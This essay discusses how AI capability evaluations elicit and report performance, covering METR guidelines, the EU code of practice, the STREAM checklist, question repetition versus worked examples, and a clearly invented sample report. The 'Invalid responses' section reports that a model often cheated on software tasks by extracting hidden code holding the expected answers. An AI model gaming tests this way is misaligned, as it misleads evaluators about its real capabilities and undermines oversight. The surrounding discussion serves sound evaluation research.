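METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published guidelines for making upper estimates of a model's capabilities. Evaluators work on a set of development tasks, sort the model's failures by how easily someone could fix them, and then run the test tasks. They should use the best-performing version of the model and its tools. METR described its advice as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

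It sorts failures into "spurious" and "real" ones. Failing to follow a simple format is spurious, so evaluators should correct it even on the test tasks, or count the run as a success. Difficulty with mental arithmetic that the model can't avoid is real. Evaluators should try to reduce such failures on the development tasks, but not patch any that remain on the test tasks. Under these rules, worked examples that only fix the answer format remove an error that shouldn't lower an upper estimate of capability. Repeating the question to improve mental arithmetic belongs in the development phase.

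METR also has evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. In its accompanying example protocol, the test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" raise the score. For strong models that must answer immediately, repeating the question comes close to meeting that description, since it takes one line of code and no solved problems. An evaluator who has left it out of a no-CoT test should hesitate to make the declaration.

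The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places a similar requirement on its signatories. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* commits them to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, and lists prompt engineering among the methods. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant malicious users could achieve. Any such user can paste a question five times, but may lack the expertise to write good worked examples in a specialised field. If repetition helps on the task, it is therefore the more natural of the two methods to include when modelling an unskilled attacker.

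Under the code, companies must describe to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities and how its scores compare across evaluation settings. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples may be the most useful part, because a complete input shows every example and every repetition of the question, even if the description omits them. But these reports go to a regulator, and the public may never see the samples.

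For public reports, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist, which they developed with 23 experts. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Several items apply to any comparison of prompts:

- the number of questions and the exact model version
- the elicitation techniques, in sufficient detail
- the uncertainty and the number of runs
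- results under alternative test conditions

The four-cell comparison would satisfy the last item well. McCaslin and colleagues also show why small changes need recording. OpenAI turned a public multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions for its o3 model. The open-ended version may well be a better test, but outsiders can't compare its scores with earlier ones unless they know exactly what changed.

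NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026, and one of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results. The International Network builds on that draft and adds that evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one. Readers could then tell whether a score was the best from three settings or from twenty.

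METR's guidelines, the STREAM checklist, the EU code's provisions on elicitation, and the International Network's section on elicitation do not mention the number of worked examples or repeated questions. Their general wording covers both, since nobody could reproduce a prompt without knowing them. But it would not remind evaluators to record repetition if they consider it a trivial formatting choice.

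Published comparisons of developers' reports suggest that elicitation is one of the less completely reported parts of their evaluations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), by Tom Reed and two co-authors, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. All three were weaker on some items, including detailed lists of elicitation conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' disclosures with the EU code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scores based on five attempts in some tests of weapons-related knowledge. Both comparisons cover models from 2025, so they don't establish whether the three companies state how many examples and question repetitions they use when evaluating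 their latest models.

### Invalid responses

How an evaluator treats responses that break the rules can matter more than the prompt. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR published its estimate of the length of task that the model completes half the time under three ways of counting those attempts:

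| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. If METR had published only the first row, which follows its standard method, the result would have looked far more certain.

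In no-CoT tests, evaluators face the same choice about responses that contain reasoning. Greenblatt marked them as wrong, while Baherwani and colleagues discarded them. Discarding them means the prompts are no longer compared on the same questions, because each prompt loses different ones. If evaluators report the share of invalid responses for every prompt, readers can calculate how much the choice could affect the results.

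### A sample report

Everything in the following report is invented, including the model. The model has to add two numerical facts from memory, which tests whether repeating the question can replace few-shot examples.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Model X, one fixed version; temperature 0; reasoning off; reply begins with "Answer:" |
| Questions | 1,000 for the final scores; 200 others for tuning |
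| Worked examples | 0 or 10, one random set taken from the tuning questions |
| Copies of the question | 1 or 5; the instruction is not repeated with the question |
| Examples repeated too? | Yes, each example question appears five times when r = 5 |
| Settings tried | k = 5 and 10; r = 2, 5 and 10; final choice made on the tuning questions |
| Other example sets | On the tuning questions, two other sets of ten changed accuracy by up to 1.5 points |
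| Runs | One per question and prompt |
| Invalid responses | Counted as wrong |

| Prompt | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | Invalid | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, a(0, 1) | 58.0% | 1.6 | 4.0% | 70 |
| Ten examples, a(10, 1) | 66.0% | 1.5 | 1.0% | 820 |
| Five repeats, a(0, 5) | 72.0% | 1.4 | 2.0% | 190 |
| Both, a(10, 5) | 74.0% | 1.4 | 1.0% | 2,140 |

| Comparison (first against second) | Only first right | Only second right | Difference (points) | 95% interval | McNemar p-value |
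|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples against plain | 150 | 70 | +8.0 | 5.1 to 10.9 | below 0.001 |
| Repeats against plain | 190 | 50 | +14.0 | 11.1 to 16.9 | below 0.001 |
| Repeats against examples | 140 | 80 | +6.0 | 3.1 to 8.9 | below 0.001 |
| Both against examples | 130 | 50 | +8.0 | 5.4 to 10.6 | below 0.001 |
| Both against repeats | 70 | 50 | +2.0 | −0.1 to 4.1 | 0.08 |

The interaction is 74 − 66 − 72 + 58 = −6.0 points, with a standard error of 1.8 calculated from the results for each question.

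We can conclude from these numbers that, for this model and task, repeating the question can replace examples, but not the other way around. Someone already using ten examples would still gain 8 points by repeating the question. Adding examples to repeated questions gains perhaps 2 points, and possibly nothing, while making the input more than eleven times as long.

A ceiling effect doesn't explain the overlap, because repeating the question also helps less with examples when the benefit is measured in odds. It multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.9 without examples and by 1.5 with them. Invalid responses explain at most part of the overlap. If they had all been right, the four scores would be 62%, 67%, 74% and 75%, and the interaction would still be −4 points.

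Anyone trying to reproduce the 74% would need the entry on whether the examples repeat their questions, because that repetition accounts for most of the 2,140 tokens in the last cell. With only the final question repeated, the prompt would take about 940 tokens.

### The cost of four cells

Evaluators may object that testing four prompts costs four times as much as testing one, and that a full grid of example and repeat counts would cost far more. The objection is serious for long tasks. METR designed its example protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, and few teams could afford to run such an evaluation four times. The International Network treats it as an open question what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise.

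The objection is weak for no-CoT tests, because each answer is only a few tokens long. The sample report's four prompts use 3,220 input tokens per question, or 3.2 million in total, which would cost about $16 at an assumed $5 per million. If the model instead wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, the four prompts would produce 40 million output tokens, which would cost $1,000 at an assumed $25 per million. That is still small compared with the cost of writing good questions, though it would rise quickly with longer tasks or more runs.

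An evaluator can compare two techniques at one setting each with four prompts instead of a full grid. If running all four on every question is impractical, the evaluator can run the main prompt on every question and the other three on a random subset. With 200 of the sample report's questions, the gain from repeats over the plain prompt would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, small enough to detect a gain of 14. The interaction would have a standard error of about 4 points, too large to detect an interaction of 6. A subset of this size can therefore show whether repetition matters, but the evaluator shouldn't use it to claim that the techniques are or aren't redundant.

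Some of the missing information could be provided without running new experiments. For example, Greenblatt had already measured the a(10, 1) score for Opus 4.5 on the sums of facts but did not report it.
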